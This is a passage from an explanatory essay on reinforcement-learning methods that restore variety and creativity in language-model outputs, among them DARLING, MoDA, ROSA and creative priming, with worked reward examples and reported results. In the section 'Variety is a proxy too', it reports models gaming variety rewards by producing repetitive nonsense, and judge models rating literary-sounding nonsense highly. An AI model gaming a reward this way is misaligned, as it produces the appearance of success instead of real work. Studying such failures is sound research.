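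Researchers have proposed several ways to change the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The three endings would get 36, 32 and 32 percent. But an ending with half the first one's reward would still get half its probability, so many mediocre endings could together be more likely than the good ones.

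GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues avoid this by setting a quality threshold. Above it, rarer answers get a bonus of b times the logarithm of how many times rarer they are than the most common good answer. With a threshold of 0.9 and b of 0.1, the three endings would earn 1.00, 1.05 and 1.09, and each would reach a probability of one third. The method deliberately ignores differences in quality above the threshold. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each correct solution the model finds and train it on all of them equally often, which raised accuracy and variety, as measured by exact checks.

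Storing one example of each solution requires a way to tell whether two outputs differ. A program can compare two colourings, but deciding whether two stories share an idea takes judgement, so each method for restoring variety in writing needs some substitute for that judgement.

### Multiplying quality by variety

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes a method called DARLING, which uses a trained classifier to sort a group of answers by meaning. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, write its reward as

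reward = quality × (G − number of answers with the same meaning) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group and the count includes the answer itself. Suppose that in five of eight stories the lovers reunite, and each of the five has a quality of 0.8. They earn 0.8 × 3/7 = 0.34. A story in which a letter never arrives, with a quality of 0.6 and no close match, keeps its full 0.6. Unlike the reward for Nerdy answers, this one falls as an idea becomes common within the group.

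*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the method outperformed ordinary GRPO on both quality and variety, in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The quality scores come from AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, benchmarks in which language models judge the responses.

Multiplication can also reward bad writing for being different. A muddled story with a quality of 0.4 would earn more than any of the five stories about the lovers if no other story resembled it.

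### Separate modes

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles. The system prompt contains only "You are role 1", or another number, and the model learns in training to answer differently in each role. Without a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits factual questions.

For each request, the model answers once in every role. A reward model scores the quality of each answer, and a program measures how far its embedding is from the nearest of the other five. The program uses the nearest answer rather than the average because one very unusual answer could raise the average distance of five near-copies, and so their scores. An answer earns a distance bonus only if its quality passes a threshold, which the method sets for each request from five answers by the original model. Penalties discourage long answers and switches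 to another language, both of which can raise the distance without adding an idea.

In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original, Qwen3-8B, named about 18. Its average score on seven general tests, in subjects such as mathematics and reading, also rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. But those tests don't measure the quality of its varied answers, because the model wasn't given a role when it took them. Results on NoveltyBench, which scores open-ended answers automatically, were more mixed.

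| NoveltyBench | Reasoning off, before | Reasoning off, after | Reasoning on, before | Reasoning on, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between answers | 0.224 | 0.470 | 0.258 | 0.800 |
| Quality | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |

When the model could reason before answering, the method tripled the distance but reduced quality by almost a third. Removing the quality reward produced the most variety, but accuracy on the general tests collapsed in the numbered roles.

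One published example shows what such distances can miss. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. It seems to have favored titles containing "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is an odd choice for a list of the best books.

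### A score for value and originality

The distance measures above compare a model's answers with one another. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, score each answer by two probabilities that a language model can calculate:

score = v × log P(request given answer) − o × log P(answer given request)

The weights v and o set the balance between the two terms. The first term stands for value, because an answer probably fulfils the request if the model could easily predict the request from it. The second stands for originality, because it is large when the model was unlikely to write that answer.

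Suppose the request is for a poem about the sea and both weights are 1. The probabilities in the table are invented and are much larger than those of real poems.

| Answer | P(request given answer) | P(answer given request) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical poem | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Unusual poem | 0.4 | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| Near-gibberish | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |

The unusual poem rightly scores highest, but the near-gibberish scores higher than the typical poem because its extreme improbability makes up for its lack of value. Franceschelli and Musolesi average the logarithms over the words and put the two terms on a common scale, which makes this problem less likely but still possible. Restating the request in a poem could also raise the poem's value score, since it makes the request easy to guess.

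They report that, in experiments on poetry and mathematics, the score correlates with measures of value and originality designed for each task, and that training on it can raise both quality and variety. Those measures don't show whether readers would prefer the poems.

### Uncertainty about the reward

A request for a story leaves out most of what a particular reader would like. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue that variety is the sensible response to this uncertainty. Their method, ROSA, replaces a single reward function with a collection of possible ones. In its main version, the model writes several outputs, the method picks a reward function at random, and only the output that scores highest under that function counts.

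Suppose 60 percent of readers want a tragic ending and 40 percent a happy one. A reward model that averages their tastes gives the tragic ending 0.6 and the happy one 0.4, so ordinary training makes every ending tragic, much as image generators turned a mild preference for brightness into a rule. Now suppose the model writes two stories for each reader, with probability p of a tragic ending each time, and earns 1 if either story has the ending that reader wants. Its average reward is

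0.6 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4 × [1 − p²]

If every ending is tragic, this is 0.6. It peaks at 0.76 when p is 0.6, so the best policy produces each kind of ending in proportion to the readers who want it. An ending that nobody wants gets no reward, however unusual it is, which makes this reward harder to exploit than a bonus for distance.

Variety can make a reader who sees only one story less likely to get the ending they want. At p = 0.6, the story has that ending 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if every ending is tragic. If tastes were split evenly, both figures would be 50 percent.

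The designers also have to supply the collection of reward functions. Ratings like those in *Artificial Hivemind*, where 25 people judged each answer, could help if designers kept the disagreements between raters instead of averaging the scores. ROSA's large-scale experiments are on reasoning problems, so they don't show whether people would like the stories it produced.

### Variety is a proxy too

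Distance between texts is only a proxy for having more good ideas, and a model can hack it.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The models kept using new words, but the embeddings of their conversations stayed close to where they had started. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely. Since the models' weights never changed during a conversation, reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of sameness. Text may also become repetitive when models keep building on their own output.

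Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 36 times as large, but its conversations moved less in meaning from their starting point, with the distance falling from 0.15 to 0.02.

Another intervention used GRPO to reward variety directly. It was the only one of the 13 that significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. The researchers read the transcripts and found repetitive, often nonsensical text. The conversations were far apart because each ended up repeating a different sequence. For example, an embedding would place a conversation that only repeated the word "copper" far from one that only repeated "seven", although neither contained an idea.

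This would have looked like a success on the automatic measure alone. A quality threshold like MoDA's would probably reject obvious nonsense, but the threshold depends on a reward model, and Heilig's experiments showed that a language model can give nonsense high scores if it sounds literary.

A more direct check is to ask readers, as Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) did in *CreativeInstruct*, which uses imitation instead of a reward. They generated texts by switching between a base model, which is more varied, and its post-trained version, which follows instructions better. They then marked the passages from the base model and trained the post-trained model to imitate the marked texts, so that it learned when to switch into the freer style by itself. Human judges found the resulting model's stories more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3 percent of comparisons.

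Training a model to write more creative stories can make them less relevant to the request. A language model also rated the stories for relevance, and those ratings fell for all five models that Sahu and colleagues trained. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5, although its stories scored higher than before on a separate reward model for writing quality.

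### The creative paradox

Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, think that rewarding creative outputs is partly self-defeating. When a model is rewarded for writing something original, training makes it more likely to produce the same output again, and each repetition is less original than the last. They call this the creative paradox. It doesn't arise in Go, because a winning move still wins when it is repeated.

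They address this by training a separate priming model instead of the writing model. The priming model reads the request and writes a short text, called a primer, that suggests how to approach it. The writing model, whose weights never change, reads the request and the primer and writes the answers. They train the priming model with GRPO and reward it when the answers are good, differ from one another and differ from what the writing model produces without a primer. The reward also includes a language model's score for the primers and terms for variety among them. All these factors are multiplied together, so a primer that fails badly on any of them receives a low reward.

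To test this, they had each system write 64 answers to every request in NoveltyBench and counted those that were novel, good and distinct from the others. Priming produced 22.8 such answers per request on average, while two methods that trained the writing model directly produced 16.4 and 7.6. Giving one of the direct methods more answers to learn from did not bring its results up to the level of priming and sometimes made them worse, as expected from the paradox.

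The priming model had trained only with Qwen3-8B, but its primers also worked on four commercial models, increasing the number of distinct answers by 4.5 to 10 times and raising quality by 0.5 to 4.6 percent. This suggests that the priming model had learned advice of some general use rather than a way to exploit one model. The scores came from reward models and embeddings, so they don't show whether people would find the answers more creative.

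The paradox is only a tendency. Networks generalise, so a reward for one unusual metaphor can teach a model to produce others as well as to repeat that one. Priming also moves the problem to the priming model, which learns from its own successes and could settle on a few primers. The terms for variety among primers are meant to prevent this, and they rely on embeddings, as the reward in Kong and colleagues' experiment probably did. Keeping the writing model fixed offers some protection, because training can't teach it to write nonsense.

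That model also limits the search to answers it could already write, although a good primer may make a very rare one common. The system measures novelty against a fixed set of unprimed answers. If millions of people used the same priming model, the ideas it produced most often would become as familiar as the river of time, but the system would still count them as new unless designers stored its earlier answers, as in DeepMind's chess project.
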